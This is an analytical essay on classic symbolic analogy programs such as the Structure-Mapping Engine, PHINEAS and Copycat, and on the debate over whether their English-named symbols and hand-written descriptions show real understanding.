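The published procedure also seems to yield the inference that gravity between the nucleus and the electron causes their attraction. This comes from copying s6, which includes the attraction in the solar system and gives gravity as its cause. A physicist would reject the inference because, although the nucleus and the electron do attract each other by gravity, the electrical force between them is about 10³⁹ times stronger, and a4 already gives the opposite charges as the cause. The program does check for contradictions, but it rejects a statement only if the target already contains the same predicate with the same arguments in a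 different order, as when both A > B and B > A would appear.

Falkenhainer and colleagues call each inference a surmise and leave other programs to test it. They divide analogy into three stages: retrieving a similar case from memory, mapping it onto the present one, and evaluating the result. The engine simulates the mapping stage and scores each match only on its structure.

### Renaming the objects

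Replacing "sun", "planet", "nucleus" and "electron" with k1, k2, k3 and k4 changes only the names in the output. The program pairs objects by the places they occupy in the relations, not by their names, which is why Fluffy could correspond to Squeaky.

Misleading names make no difference either. If someone swaps the two names in the solar system, so that "planet" stands for the massive central body and "sun" for the small one orbiting it, the program pairs "planet" with the nucleus and "sun" with the electron, with the same score of 6.03. A reader who didn't know about the swap would think the program had made a bad mistake about astronomy, although it had done exactly what it did before.

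### Renaming a relation in both descriptions

The result is the same if we replace ATTRACTS with G17 in both descriptions. The program tests whether two predicates are the same, and G17 is the same as G17. We can do this to every predicate, provided that we keep the declarations of which ones are functions and which are commutative. After such a renaming, the inference about the electron looks like this:

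```
R4(R5(R1(F1(k3), F1(k4)), R2(k3, k4)), R3(k4, k3))
```

R4 was originally CAUSE, and even this word can be replaced without changing the match. The program favoured s4 because it contains other statements, not because it is about a cause, although causes seem central to the analogy. Other programs were less general. Gentner describes one by Patrick Winston that counts only the predicates in causal chains. If that program recognises causes by name, renaming CAUSE in the data but not in the program would stop it from working.

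The published listing contains an accidental renaming of this type. Falkenhainer and colleagues gave each statement a short name, and they named the statement that the two charges have opposite signs ">charge", which suggests that one charge is greater than the other. The name was presumably left over from an earlier version. It could mislead a person, but the program uses it only to find the statement again.

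### Renaming a relation in one description

If we replace ATTRACTS with PULLS in the description of the atom and leave the solar system's unchanged, an English reader will see hardly any difference. But the program can no longer pair the two attractions, because it matches relations only if their predicates are identical.

The program still finds the mass mapping, because the difference in mass and the revolving still pair the sun with the nucleus. Under the published rules, the mapping's score falls from 6.03 to about 5.1, but it still ranks first. The program also copies the cause of the revolving to the atom as before, but the attraction in that cause no longer has a counterpart there, so the program adds ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) as a new conjecture. A person would see that the atom's description already contains the same information as PULLS(nucleus, electron).

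If we also change GREATER to EXCEEDS, REVOLVE-AROUND to ORBITS and CAUSE to BRINGS-ABOUT in the atom, the two descriptions have no relations in common, and the only remaining matches come from the word MASS. These matches support two mappings, one pairing the sun with the nucleus and the other pairing it with the electron. Both score 1.87 by the same arithmetic, so the program doesn't rank one above the other. If we then change MASS to INERTIA, it finds no matches at all, although a physics student could still see the analogy in the two descriptions.

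Northwestern University's page *Structure-Mapping Engine, Version 4* provides source code and examples for a later version of the program, so anyone who can run Common Lisp can try such renamings. The scores may differ from those of 1989 because the newer version merges pairs by a faster method that doesn't always find the best mapping.

### The exception for functions

Functions don't have to be identical to match. If we change only MASS to INERTIA in the atom, the program still pairs the two quantities because they fill the same places in GREATER. The mass mapping still scores highest, at about 5.65. The crossed mapping disappears because it depended entirely on the repetition of the word MASS.

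Falkenhainer and colleagues justify the exception by saying that functions are an indirect way of referring to things. An analogy can replace the sun with the nucleus, so it should also be able to replace the pressure in a beaker with the temperature of a cup of coffee. They need this for their main example, in which water flows from high pressure to low and heat flows from high temperature to low. If functions had to be identical, the program couldn't pair the pressure difference with the temperature difference, and the analogy depends on that pairing.

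Falkenhainer and colleagues also tested whether the program could do without the rule that matched relations must be identical. Their "free-for-all" rules let any predicate match any other, apart from a restriction on commutative ones. On the water and heat example, the program made 74 match hypotheses instead of 14, and four mappings tied for first place. One of its inferences was GREATER(LIQUID(coffee), DIAMETER(ice-cube)), which would mean that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the diameter of the ice cube. They conclude that structure alone is not enough to guide a matcher, and that requiring identical relations helps ensure that the two descriptions are similar in meaning.

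### Allowing for synonyms

The rule that only identical predicates can match is still too strict for ordinary language, as Gentner knew. In her original paper, she considers letting similar predicates match, but objects that we would then have to explain what makes them similar. If the answer is that their parts are similar, the same question arises about the parts. She assumes instead that similar predicates have some identical parts. For example, ATTRACTS and PULLS might both contain a predicate for exerting a force towards oneself.

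One way to use this idea is minimal ascension, which Falkenhainer and colleagues were exploring in 1989. It requires a hierarchy of predicates, in which ATTRACTS and PULLS might both come under EXERTS-FORCE-ON. The program can then match them because they share an ancestor, but it gives the match less support the further apart they are in the hierarchy. Another way is to rewrite a description at a different level of detail before matching it. Descriptions of what happens in a Greek myth and a Norse myth might share many predicates, even though GREEK-MYTH and NORSE-MYTH share none. Falkenhainer and colleagues suggest running the engine repeatedly and using the definitions of predicates to move between levels until it finds a useful match.

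Gentner and Forbus still rely on this approach. In their example, Fido races around after Fluffy while Mary repeatedly texts Fred, and a person might recode both events as pursuing. The current engine starts with matches that are identical or nearly so. *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) also describes match filters, which let a larger model constrain the mapping.

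With a hierarchy, changing ATTRACTS to PULLS in the atom would no longer remove the match, but changing it to G17 still would, unless someone added G17 in the right place. The hierarchy lets the program match more predicates by specifying which ones are alike, but the program also has to be given that information.

### Who decided that the two attractions were the same?

The three renamings show that the program uses whether two statements contain the same word, but not what the word means in English. It checks whether both contain ATTRACTS, but does not use the fact that the word means pulling something closer. It would also match ATTRACTS(sun, planet) with ATTRACTS(singer, crowd) if someone had used the word to describe a concert.

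Matching words is a useful guide only if whoever writes the descriptions uses the same word for the same relation. The sun attracts a planet by gravity, which depends on their masses, whereas a nucleus attracts an electron because they have opposite charges. The writers could reasonably have used GRAVITATIONALLY-ATTRACTS in one description and ELECTRICALLY-ATTRACTS in the other, and the program would not have paired them. They had good reason to use one word, since both forces draw two bodies together and weaken with the square of the distance. But neither description mentions distance, so the program could not have derived this reason from them, and the match depends on a person having already seen the two kinds of attraction as alike.

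It is easier to watch this happening in another example by Falkenhainer and colleagues, because they print the original stories as well as the descriptions. In one story, a hawk called Karla survives a hunter's attack and offers him some of her feathers for his arrows. In the other, a small country called Zerdia survives an attack by its neighbour and offers to sell it computers. Here are some phrases from the stories, with the predicates that the researchers used for them:

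| Hawk story | Country story | In both descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| knew | realized | REALIZE |
| offered to give | offered to sell | OFFER |
| grateful | very pleased | HAPPINESS equal to high |
| pledged | promised | PROMISE |
| shoot | attack | ATTACK |

None of these choices is unreasonable, but each settles a question about meaning before the program starts. Somebody had to decide that giving feathers and selling computers were similar enough to share a predicate, and that the price of the computers didn't matter. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that a story can be translated into predicates in many ways. To avoid favouring particular examples, they built a standard vocabulary and reused it in all their experiments, but critics later accused them of tailoring their descriptions anyway.

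The program still had to choose among many possible pairings for these stories, which contain far more objects and statements than the atom and the solar system. Those have two objects each, so there are only two complete ways to pair them. The program gave the country story a score of 22.4 as an analogy to the hawk story, but gave only 16.8 to a third story, in which a sportsman kills an eagle with an arrow that carries her own feathers. The third story shares more surface details with the hawk story, including a bird, a hunter and feathers, but its events don't have the same causes. Across five sets of stories, the program's scores agreed well with people's judgements of which analogies were sounder.

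This is good evidence that the program models something about how people compare two situations once they have described them, but it isn't evidence about how people come to describe both in the same terms. Gentner did not claim to explain that. She says the descriptions are meant to reflect how people construe a situation, so her theory takes the construal as given.

Gentner and Forbus say that the engine's early input descriptions were mostly hand-coded, but that for the past two decades it has mostly worked on descriptions computed by other systems, such as programs for language and vision. One of these, CogSketch, takes a drawing and works out which shapes are above, inside or touching others. If it writes ABOVE in its descriptions of two drawings, the two arrangements are treated as alike because of its procedure for computing ABOVE from the positions of the shapes, not because a person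 judged them alike. The engine still only checks whether the two words are the same.

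## The view that the words are only labels

Someone who reads ATTRACTS(sun, planet) may think of gravity or of a diagram in a school textbook. According to the view that the words are only labels, the reader supplies all of these associations. Its holders can grant that BACON finds formulas and that the Structure-Mapping Engine matches descriptions well, but they deny that either program has the concept of a planet.

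### Wishful mnemonics

In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds people what a piece of code does. McDermott calls a mnemonic wishful when it describes only what the programmer hopes the code will do. Naming a routine SORT misleads nobody, because everyone knows what sorting is and can check whether the list comes out in order. Understanding has no such specification, so a researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott advises him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

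McDermott gave the same advice about data. AI researchers often stored knowledge in semantic networks, in which labelled links join labelled nodes. To record that happiness is a state of mind, they might draw a link called IS-A from a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious". If the program has a rule that copies properties along such links, so that whatever holds of G1073 also holds of happiness, the link does something definite that the programmer can describe without using the word "is".

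McDermott admitted that he made these mistakes too, and ended the paper by saying that most AI workers were responsible people who produced good work despite the pitfalls. His advice is compatible with G0034 implementing some part of understanding. He only wanted researchers to argue for that claim.

Falkenhainer's PHINEAS, a program built around the Structure-Mapping Engine to learn physics by analogy, happens to follow this advice. In one run that Forbus and colleagues report, it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. It then constructed a new process, with temperature in place of pressure, and tested it against the original observation. The program called this process PROCESS-1, and Forbus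 and colleagues call it heat flow "for simplicity". Nobody will credit the program with insight because of the name PROCESS-1, so anyone who wants to call the process heat flow has to justify this by what it predicts about bricks and water. However, people had chosen the rest of the program's vocabulary, including its words for temperature and immersion.

### The Eliza effect

Words can also mislead people who never see a program's code. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) reproduces its most famous conversation in *EP 2.2*. A woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When she mentions her mother, it prints a request to hear more about her family.

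The answer about the boyfriend requires little more than replacing "my" with "your" and "me" with "you". If she had typed "My k4 made me come here", the same replacements would have produced "YOUR K4 MADE YOU COME HERE", and she would probably have noticed that the program didn't understand her. For the answer about her family, the program needs a rule that connects the string "mother" with the string "family". Typing "k9" instead of "mother" would trigger that rule only if someone had added "k9" to it.

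In *Three Play Effects*, Wardrip-Fruin recounts Weizenbaum's reports that many users assumed such coherent replies must come from very complex software. Some at first took the program for something close to HAL, the fictional computer that can understand and produce any human language. The misunderstanding was so common that computer scientists named it the Eliza effect.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote the 1992 critique with Chalmers and French, thought the same thing was happening to readers of AI research. In *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, a preface in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (Hofstadter, 1995), he defines the Eliza effect as people's susceptibility to reading far more understanding than is warranted into the symbols, especially words, that computers string together. He gives the trivial example of someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful for a deposit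 because "THANK YOU" appears on its screen.

Hofstadter's more serious example is analogy programs. He argues that a program said to make an analogy between water flow and heat flow at best constructs a correspondence "between two sparse and meaningless data structures", in which some of the strings are spelled like the English words "heat" and "water". A research article may print these data structures just below drawings of the two situations. The drawings and the data structures feel alike to a human reader, so it seems natural to write that the computer made an analogy between the situations themselves.

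### What a program would have to know about water

Hofstadter also states the minimum it would take to change his mind. He thinks a computer "must know what water is" before we say that it made an analogy involving water flow. It must know that water is a wet, colourless liquid, that gravity affects it, and that when it flows somewhere else it is no longer where it was. It must also know that water takes the shape of its container, that wood floats on it, that it can gain and lose heat, "and so on ad infinitum".

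Writing such facts into the data is not enough. As Hofstadter notes, the Structure-Mapping Engine receives the assertion Liquid(water), so the fact that water is a liquid is already there in some sense. A person who knows that water is a liquid can work out whether it would fill the corners of a square tank. The program cannot, because it has no rule that connects LIQUID with shape.

When Hofstadter objected that the engine knows only the syntactic structure of the situations it compares, Forbus and colleagues called this "a fair complaint for some examples". They made an exception for descriptions from qualitative physics programs, which reason about quantities rising and falling without exact figures. In those programs, many rules connect the terms. PHINEAS has 64 general rules about its physical domain and descriptions of nine physical processes. It also encodes the fact that an object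 immersed in a liquid is in contact with it, which would fit on Hofstadter's list. PHINEAS needed this kind of knowledge in the brick example to work out what could serve as a path for heat, as a pipe does for water.

It is unclear how many such facts a program needs. Nobody knows an infinite list of facts about water, and a small child who has never seen wood float can still notice that sand pours like water. If knowledge of water comes in degrees, PHINEAS has slightly more of it than the engine alone, and both have far less than the child.

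### Renaming a program that understands

Suppose somebody built a symbolic program that met Hofstadter's condition as well as any adult does. It answers questions about puddles, kettles and leaking roofs, and it draws sensible conclusions from facts that are new to it. We then replace every internal symbol in its data and rules with an arbitrary string, and update the dictionary that connects the symbols to the English words it reads and prints. Every rule that applied before still applies, so the program gives the same answers in the same English.

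Consistent renaming therefore leaves this program's behaviour unchanged, as it does with the Structure-Mapping Engine. We would get this result whether or not the program understood, so it can't be evidence that the program doesn't understand. Similarly, no part of a French speaker's brain is labelled "water", and a neuroscientist who relabelled the cells in her notes would not change anyone's thoughts.

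The sceptic is right that the test shows the program makes no use of what its labels mean in English. To conclude that its symbols mean nothing, she must also show that nothing else about the program gives them meaning. That requires saying what would give a symbol meaning and showing that the program lacks it. Hofstadter's condition is that the program must have knowledge. Another sceptic might require contact with actual water, and a third might hold that no program could ever qualify.

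These sceptics agree about the Structure-Mapping Engine, but they should disagree about PHINEAS. Those who require knowledge should give PHINEAS a little credit for its rules about liquids, even though every rule would still work if its terms were renamed, while those who require contact with water should give it none. Forbus and colleagues themselves say that none of the models in the dispute has "true external reference". A sceptic who gives PHINEAS no credit is no longer relying on the renaming test.

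McDermott's later career also illustrates why a further premise is needed. In the foreword to *Epistemology and Cognition*, Fetzer (1991) summarises a chapter in which Yorick Wilks criticises McDermott's work on representing knowledge in logic. Wilks traces that work to a mistaken belief that networks of inferential relations might be sufficient. Even if Wilks was right, this would not undermine McDermott's warning about names, because someone can stop trusting labels and still be wrong about what should replace them.

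The other half of the test is our own opinion of the program, which may fall only because the program has become hard to read. If someone scrambled the names in the code of a strong chess program, most readers would make little sense of it, although it would play as well as before. It would be fairer to replace the names and then explain what the program does with each symbol. McDermott's proposal allows for this, since a researcher can defend G0034 by explaining how it works.

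Labels are also useful as documentation. A reader can see from the word ATTRACTS which fact the researcher meant to encode, and a program written entirely in strings like G0034 would be very hard to maintain. But the label's usefulness to readers is no reason to think that the program knows the fact.

### Deleting knowledge instead of renaming it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human rationality, develops McDermott's idea in *Truly Part of You*. He writes, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." Someone who saw only the renamed symbols G1071(G1072, G1073) could not tell whether the program was meant to represent hamburgers, apples or happiness.

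The relations among symbols sometimes show what the symbols mean, if enough of those relations are left. If someone replaces every number in an addition table with an arbitrary string, a patient reader can still work out which number each string stands for. The string that makes no difference when added to the others must be zero. Among the rest, only one isn't the sum of two strings other than zero, so it must be one. Two is then one plus one, and the reader can continue through the whole table. A single statement about happiness contains no such clues.

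Yudkowsky then asks whether a system could regenerate a fact after somebody deleted it. A program that has only recorded Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen can't recover the line until a person enters it again, whereas a program that can add will work it out. Similarly, someone who has heard from a physicist that light is waves can answer "Waves!" when asked what light is made of, but if he forgot this he would have to go back to the physicist. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he forgot all the proofs, but he is less sure that he would notice the theorem if he forgot that too.

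Unlike consistent renaming, this test gives different results for different programs. If we delete Kepler's law from BACON's output and leave the table, the program finds the law again. If we delete the table, it can't observe the planets to rebuild it. If we delete the attraction between the nucleus and the electron, and the statement of its cause, from the description of the atom, the Structure-Mapping Engine can restore the attraction as part of a candidate inference by copying it from the solar system. If we delete the attraction from both descriptions, the engine has nothing to copy. Both programs can recover from shallow deletions without help from the English words.

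As a general test of understanding, regeneration is too strict for some facts. Nobody could work out a friend's telephone number after forgetting it, but people understand what the number is for. It is also too lenient, because a pocket calculator can regenerate any sum, including the total of a grocery bill, though its numbers don't refer to groceries. The test measures how well a piece of knowledge is connected to the rest of a system's knowledge, which is one reasonable sign of understanding.

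However, Yudkowsky requires more than connections between facts. He points out that someone who has seen a beaver chewing a log can recognise the next one, whatever people call it, while someone who has only been told facts about "beavers" may not. A program with a thousand well-connected rules about beavers could regenerate many of them after they were deleted and still not recognise a beaver, so passing the deletion test would not satisfy his requirement.

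### The dispute over the word "discover"

In 1992, Chalmers and colleagues wrote that the Structure-Mapping Engine "is said to discover an analogy between an atom and the solar system". Forbus and colleagues replied that they didn't know who had said this, but "it certainly was not said by us". They argued that discovering an analogy also requires spontaneously retrieving one of the two situations, as when someone puzzling over the atom happens to think of the solar system. The engine only compares situations, so they built a separate program, MAC/FAC, for retrieval. It searches a memory of cases with a simple matcher, then uses the engine to choose among the results.

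This reply corrects the record about their claims, but it doesn't answer the complaint about labels. Suppose MAC/FAC had a thousand cases in memory and picked out the solar system when given the atom. By Forbus and colleagues' definition, it would have discovered the analogy. If its simple matcher also checks only whether predicates are the same, we could rename every predicate in its memory and in the description of the atom, and it would pick out the same case. Hofstadter could still object that the program doesn't know what an atom is.

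Hofstadter wrote that his remarks were "not meant as a criticism of the developers of SME". He was criticising how easily people inside and outside AI accept descriptions of programs in human terms. He argues that "even sophisticates like Boden and Waldrop" misunderstand such language, and so rejects the defence that it is harmless shorthand which spares researchers some awkward phrases and which nobody would misunderstand. Mitchell Waldrop, a science writer, had praised the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME). Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, had written about ACME, an analogy program by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard. Hofstadter thought that she attributed "almost uncanny powers of understanding" to quite a simple program.

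Two examples can't show how common the mistake is among experts, but they do show that experts can make it. Hofstadter also thinks that researchers have an incentive to be vague, because they can't get away with openly describing a program as a person but benefit when readers infer more than they wrote. He admits that he wants to boast about his programs too. He also had a stake in the matter, because publicity for programs that seemed to rival Galileo and Kepler made his own group's work on small puzzles look trivial.

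One of those puzzles is to work out what ijk should become if abc becomes abd. Hofstadter named the program that solves them Copycat to play down its expertise, but in *The Copycat Project* he and Mitchell introduce it as a program "designed to be able to discover insightful analogies". Its roughly 60 concepts are nodes in a network, with names such as "successor" and "opposite". Replacing those names with arbitrary strings wouldn't change its answers, provided the links between the nodes and the numbers attached to them stayed the same.

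Forbus and colleagues argue that Copycat's knowledge is as limited as that of their own program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. Copycat has no information about the shapes of letters, so it cannot detect that b looks like a flipped p. Hofstadter and Mitchell left out shapes and sounds because the puzzles don't depend on them. For these puzzles, b is little more than the letter between a and c, and Copycat has that information. The label "b" therefore overstates Copycat's knowledge much less than "water" overstates the Structure-Mapping Engine's. The label "opposite" is harder to defend, because people also apply that concept to hot and cold or to buying and selling, whereas Copycat can apply it only to pairs such as leftmost and rightmost.

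## The view that a program must build its own representations

Anyone who denies that a program's labels show it has concepts still has to explain what would show it. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) suggest that people show they have concepts when they make sense of a confusing situation, largely by choosing what matters in it. A program that starts from a finished description does not have to do this, so its success is little evidence that it has the concepts its labels name.

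### Choosing what matters

The passages from the paper in *CCM* give examples of perception at the level of concepts, such as recognising sadness in a tone of voice, seeing a threat on a chessboard, and coming to understand the Iran-Contra affair in terms of Watergate. Someone who makes this last comparison has to see, among thousands of facts about the two scandals, that the secrecy and the denials matter and that the address of the break-in doesn't, without being given a list of the relevant facts.

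The right representation depends on the context and on what the perceiver wants to do. Rutvik Desai (1997), in *Why the Fight is Not Mistaken*, points out that a description of life that helps with "Life is a journey" is unlikely to help with "Life is a bed of roses". His other example concerns the form of a description. The Structure-Mapping Engine can compare heat flow to water flow only if heat is represented as an object that flows from the coffee to an ice cube. In "Coffee is like a drug", heat seems to be an attribute of the coffee that we should ignore.

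Chalmers and colleagues think that a separate "representation module" could not, even in principle, choose the descriptions and pass them to the engine. If the module described the coffee before it had any information about the comparison, it would have to treat heat as either an object or an attribute, and that choice would be wrong for one of the two analogies. They conclude that building a description and matching it must happen together, with each affecting the other.

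This conclusion goes further than the examples support. They show that a description made once, without knowing how it will be used, will often be the wrong one. A module could still take the purpose of the comparison as an input, or produce a second description when the first one failed. Much of the later dispute is about whether this would count as separating the two processes.

### The charge of tailoring

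Chalmers and colleagues also object that anyone who writes a description for the Structure-Mapping Engine has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that the program's performance is very sensitive to them. In every published example, they say, the researchers had made the choices that the analogy needed. They suspect hindsight here, as they did with BACON's tables.

Much can depend on one choice the researchers make in describing the atom. They wrote ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), but ATTRACTS(electron, nucleus) is equally true, because the two pull on each other with equal force. If they had written the second version, the engine could have matched the attraction in the atom to the one in the solar system only by pairing the electron with the sun. But the difference in mass pairs the nucleus with the sun, so the winning mapping would have left out the attraction.

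Most people would put the nucleus first, because it is the heavy body in the middle and the electron is the one that moves. These same features make the nucleus like the sun, and the program has to find that likeness.

### How Copycat solves a puzzle

Hofstadter and Mitchell meant Copycat, their letter-puzzle program, to show how a program could build its own representations. In *Copycat*, Mitchell (1990) presents it as a computer model of high-level perception. A typical puzzle is "If abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?"

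The program receives only the strings of letters. The input does not specify that b follows a in this string, or that aabbcc contains three pairs. The program also has some permanent, general knowledge of its small world. Forbus and colleagues count 26 letters, 5 numbers and 26 predicates for relations such as "successor" and "leftmost", as well as 24 types of codelet, which are small rules that each do one task.

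Some codelets look for relations and groups within a string, some for possible correspondences between items in different strings, and some for a possible rule for the change from abc to abd. They work in parallel, at least in principle, and chance partly determines which one runs next.

Copycat stores its concepts in a network called the Slipnet, which records which concepts may stand in for one another. When the program compares abc with cba, for example, it can match "successor" with "predecessor", which Hofstadter's group calls a slippage. Each link has a weight that affects how easily the slippage happens, and each concept has a number, its "conceptual depth", that makes deeper concepts less likely to slip.

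In the puzzle about aabbcc, Copycat might propose the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". If Copycat treats aabbcc as six separate letters, this rule changes the last c and gives aabbcd. But the codelets that detect sameness can also form the groups aa, bb and cc, which correspond to a, b and c. If "letter" then slips to "group", the rule applies to the whole of cc, and the answer is aabbdd. How Copycat describes aabbcc therefore depends partly on the string it is compared with.

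Copycat can also describe the same letters differently on different runs. In rssttt, it may treat ttt as a group of the letter t or as a group of three, but not as both at once. If the puzzle is to change rssttt in the same way that abc was changed to abd, the first description leads to rssuuu and the second to rsstttt. Both answers are sensible, and no researcher typed in a description that favoured either.

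A number called the temperature controls how readily the program makes unlikely slippages. It starts high and gradually falls. If the program reaches a dead end, the temperature may jump back up, and codelets then take apart some of the existing description. This can happen when the string to change is xyz, because z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet. The program can recover by reading xyz from the other end, pairing a with z and letting "successor" slip to "predecessor". It then replaces x with its predecessor, w, to get wyz.

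In a sentence that Forbus and colleagues quote, Hofstadter compares this, "on an abstract level", to the way in which "a full-scale conceptual revolution takes place in science". The program does abandon one way of representing the problem and find another, which the Structure-Mapping Engine does not do on its own. But the comparison is grand for a puzzle about three letters, and odd coming from a critic of the Eliza effect.

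### The reply of 1998

Forbus and colleagues reply that the engine's descriptions typically contain irrelevant facts, such as the difference in temperature between the sun and a planet, and misleading matches, so the program must select the best interpretation from many. Chalmers and colleagues had acknowledged that irrelevant facts were often present, but they objected that the descriptions were very small, with the relevant information "selected and ready for immediate use", and that larger ones would require a radical redesign.

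The prediction about redesign looks wrong. The engine's matching and filtering take polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the descriptions rather than exponentially. But the irrelevant facts only partly answer the charge that the descriptions were tailored, because the researchers chose those facts too. They included the sun's temperature and left out nearly everything else that people know about the sun.

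A better answer is that the researchers often didn't write the descriptions. Paul Thagard supplied the descriptions of fables and plays. CyclePad, a program that helps students learn thermodynamics, produced worked problems for MARS, which uses the engine to find equations for new problems. Thagard's descriptions came from research on analogy, so they may have been tailored to some extent, but CyclePad was built to teach engineering, so it is hard to see how its descriptions could have been.

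#### PHINEAS and the hot brick

Their main counterexample is PHINEAS, Falkenhainer's program that explains the cooling of a hot brick in water by analogy with flowing liquid. After PHINEAS had matched the two situations, its new theory of heat still had gaps. The old explanation mentioned a liquid and a path for it to flow along, and neither had an obvious counterpart in the case of the brick.

The program used its background knowledge about immersion and contact to work out what could serve as the path. A result like this may allow another round of matching, which may raise more questions. Falkenhainer calls this alternation the map/analyze cycle, and it continues until the theory is detailed enough to test.

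Forbus and colleagues call PHINEAS a "solid refutation" of the claim that a general matcher combined with independently developed modules can't build representations flexibly. They also have reason to be annoyed by a note Hofstadter added when he reprinted the 1992 paper in 1995. He wrote that Forbus had since worked on modules that build representations, but the engine's makers had already discussed PHINEAS in the 1989 paper that the critics cited.

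PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim about modules, but much weaker evidence that a program can perceive a situation for itself. The program builds a theory of what happened to the brick and the water, but its input already describes them by their changing temperatures, so it doesn't have to identify temperature as relevant and the brick's colour as irrelevant.

Forbus and colleagues also compare the sizes of the two programs:

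| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates for relations | 26 | 174 |
| Items in a sample problem | 9 | 11 |
| Statements of relations in that problem | 15 | 88 |

Forbus and colleagues conclude that PHINEAS constructs larger and more complex representations than Copycat does, but their figures don't quite establish this. Copycat created its 15 statements, such as that j is the successor of i, during the run. The 88 for PHINEAS are the statements needed to express the two situations, and the comparison doesn't show how many of those the program worked out for itself. The researchers define a measure for this, the number of facts that a program creates in understanding a problem, but give no separate figures for it.

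#### Interaction without inseparability

In their reply, Forbus and colleagues also dispute that perception and matching must be inseparable because they interact. They point out that the lungs and the heart depend on each other completely, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying breathing and circulation separately. Forbus and colleagues hold that perception and matching take turns, and they reject as a straw man the strict sequence in which perception finishes before matching begins. They add that Mitchell's own later analysis of Copycat separates the parts that build representations from the parts that compare them.

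They illustrate their view with an experiment by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner. People saw an ambiguous figure whose "hand" had three bumps of roughly equal size and a fourth of a different size. When they listed what it had in common with a figure that clearly had three prongs, they said both had three, but when they compared it with a four-pronged figure, they said both had four.

People described the same drawing differently depending on what they compared it with, which seems to be just what Chalmers and colleagues had in mind. Forbus and colleagues explain this with separate processes for vision and comparison that take turns. Visual processing first detects some bumps without identifying which are prongs. Comparison with the three-pronged figure then suggests that there are three prongs, and a second round of visual processing groups the three similar bumps. Comparison with the four-pronged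 figure suggests four, so the second round ignores the difference in size.

The experiment can't distinguish this account from a single combined process, because both predict the same answers. Forbus and colleagues had not built a program that did all this with the figures, although a related program, MAGI, had simulated a similar process for detecting the orientation of a shape. But their account only has to be possible to refute a claim about what is impossible in principle. The extracts in *CCM* say that some interplay between perception and its task is unavoidable "and therefore" that any modular approach will fail. The interplay is well supported, but the inference that any modular approach will fail because of it is not.

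#### Copycat's own hand-coding

Finally, Forbus and colleagues argue that Copycat is hand-coded too. Its designers decided which concepts may slip into which, and chose the weights and conceptual depths. Nothing outside the program constrains these numbers, so the designers could pick values that made it behave in an appealing way. Bruce Burns (1995), in a review of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, raises a similar worry about the codelets, which the designers also write in advance.

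The drawback becomes clear when a puzzle crosses from one subject to another. If abc becomes abd, should Mercury, Venus, Earth become Mercury, Venus, Mars or Mercury, Venus, Jupiter? Forbus and colleagues say that the engine could choose Mars if it had descriptions of the order of the letters and of the planets' distances from the sun. Copycat would also need a link, prepared in advance, that let "closer to the sun" slip into "earlier in the alphabet".

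The engine has a version of the same problem, as another of their examples shows. It can't match louder(Fred, Gina) with bigger(Bruno, Peewee), but it can match greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) with greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)). Someone or something has to rewrite both facts in the second form, and a person who does so has already noticed that loudness and size are both matters of degree.

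So both programs depend on choices that people made. But Copycat's designers made theirs once for all its puzzles, whereas the person who describes an atom for the engine makes new choices for that analogy. The charge of tailoring is therefore more serious for the engine's hand-written examples. Copycat's advantage depends on its world being small enough for its designers to anticipate which concepts it would need.

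### Do the two sides disagree?

Morrison and Dietrich thought that the two sides were addressing different questions. In their view, Gentner takes a "horizontal" view of analogy, looking for a process common to analogies on every subject. She takes the representations as given, so the engine does not explain where its descriptions come from. Hofstadter takes a "vertical" view, looking for how a representation arises from low-level perception, but Copycat does not explain how people can make analogies about almost anything.

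They also distinguish understanding an analogy from producing one. A student who reads that the atom is like the solar system needs to work out how the two correspond, but Rutherford had to think of the comparison. They treat the engine as a model of the student, and argue that hand-written descriptions may be legitimate in that case because the student already knows something about both things. They think the criticism of BACON is fair, since its makers presented it as a model of discovery.

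Desai replies that a student who hears "Life is a journey" must still work out which facts about life to use. If researchers supply the right facts in the right form, they have done most of the work of understanding the analogy before the program starts.

Desai seems to be right about what a full model of understanding would need, and Morrison and Dietrich are right that neither program provides it. The two sides still disagree about whether the two processes can be separated, but their disagreement is narrower than the heated exchanges suggest, since both accept that comparing two things can change how people describe them.

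### Is "successor" better earned than "attracts"?

Consistent renaming leaves both programs' results unchanged, so it can't distinguish the two labels, but changing the situation can. If somebody types abx in place of abc, Copycat no longer finds that the third letter is the successor of the second. It has a procedure for deciding where "successor" applies, and it can use this procedure on new strings. The engine has no way of deciding whether one thing attracts another, so if physicists discovered that nuclei don't attract electrons, the line ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) would stay in its input until a person deleted it.

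In this respect the word "successor" is better justified, although it justifies only a modest claim about Copycat. The program checks strings against the order of the alphabet, which its designers gave it and which it could not have discovered itself, so "next on the list" might be a fairer label. Like "opposite", "successor" also has a much narrower use in Copycat than in English, since the program applies it only to letters and small numbers.

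Copycat's advantage also doesn't depend on the most ambitious part of the 1992 argument, that building representations can't be separated from matching them. Copycat has a better claim to the word "successor" because it can apply the word to new cases, but a separate module that ran before any matching could do that too. According to *The computational modeling of analogy making*, a review of such programs, the early program ANALOGY received low-level descriptions of geometric figures from high-school IQ tests and built high-level descriptions from them. It could therefore apply its words for relations between figures to new cases too, decades before the 1992 argument.

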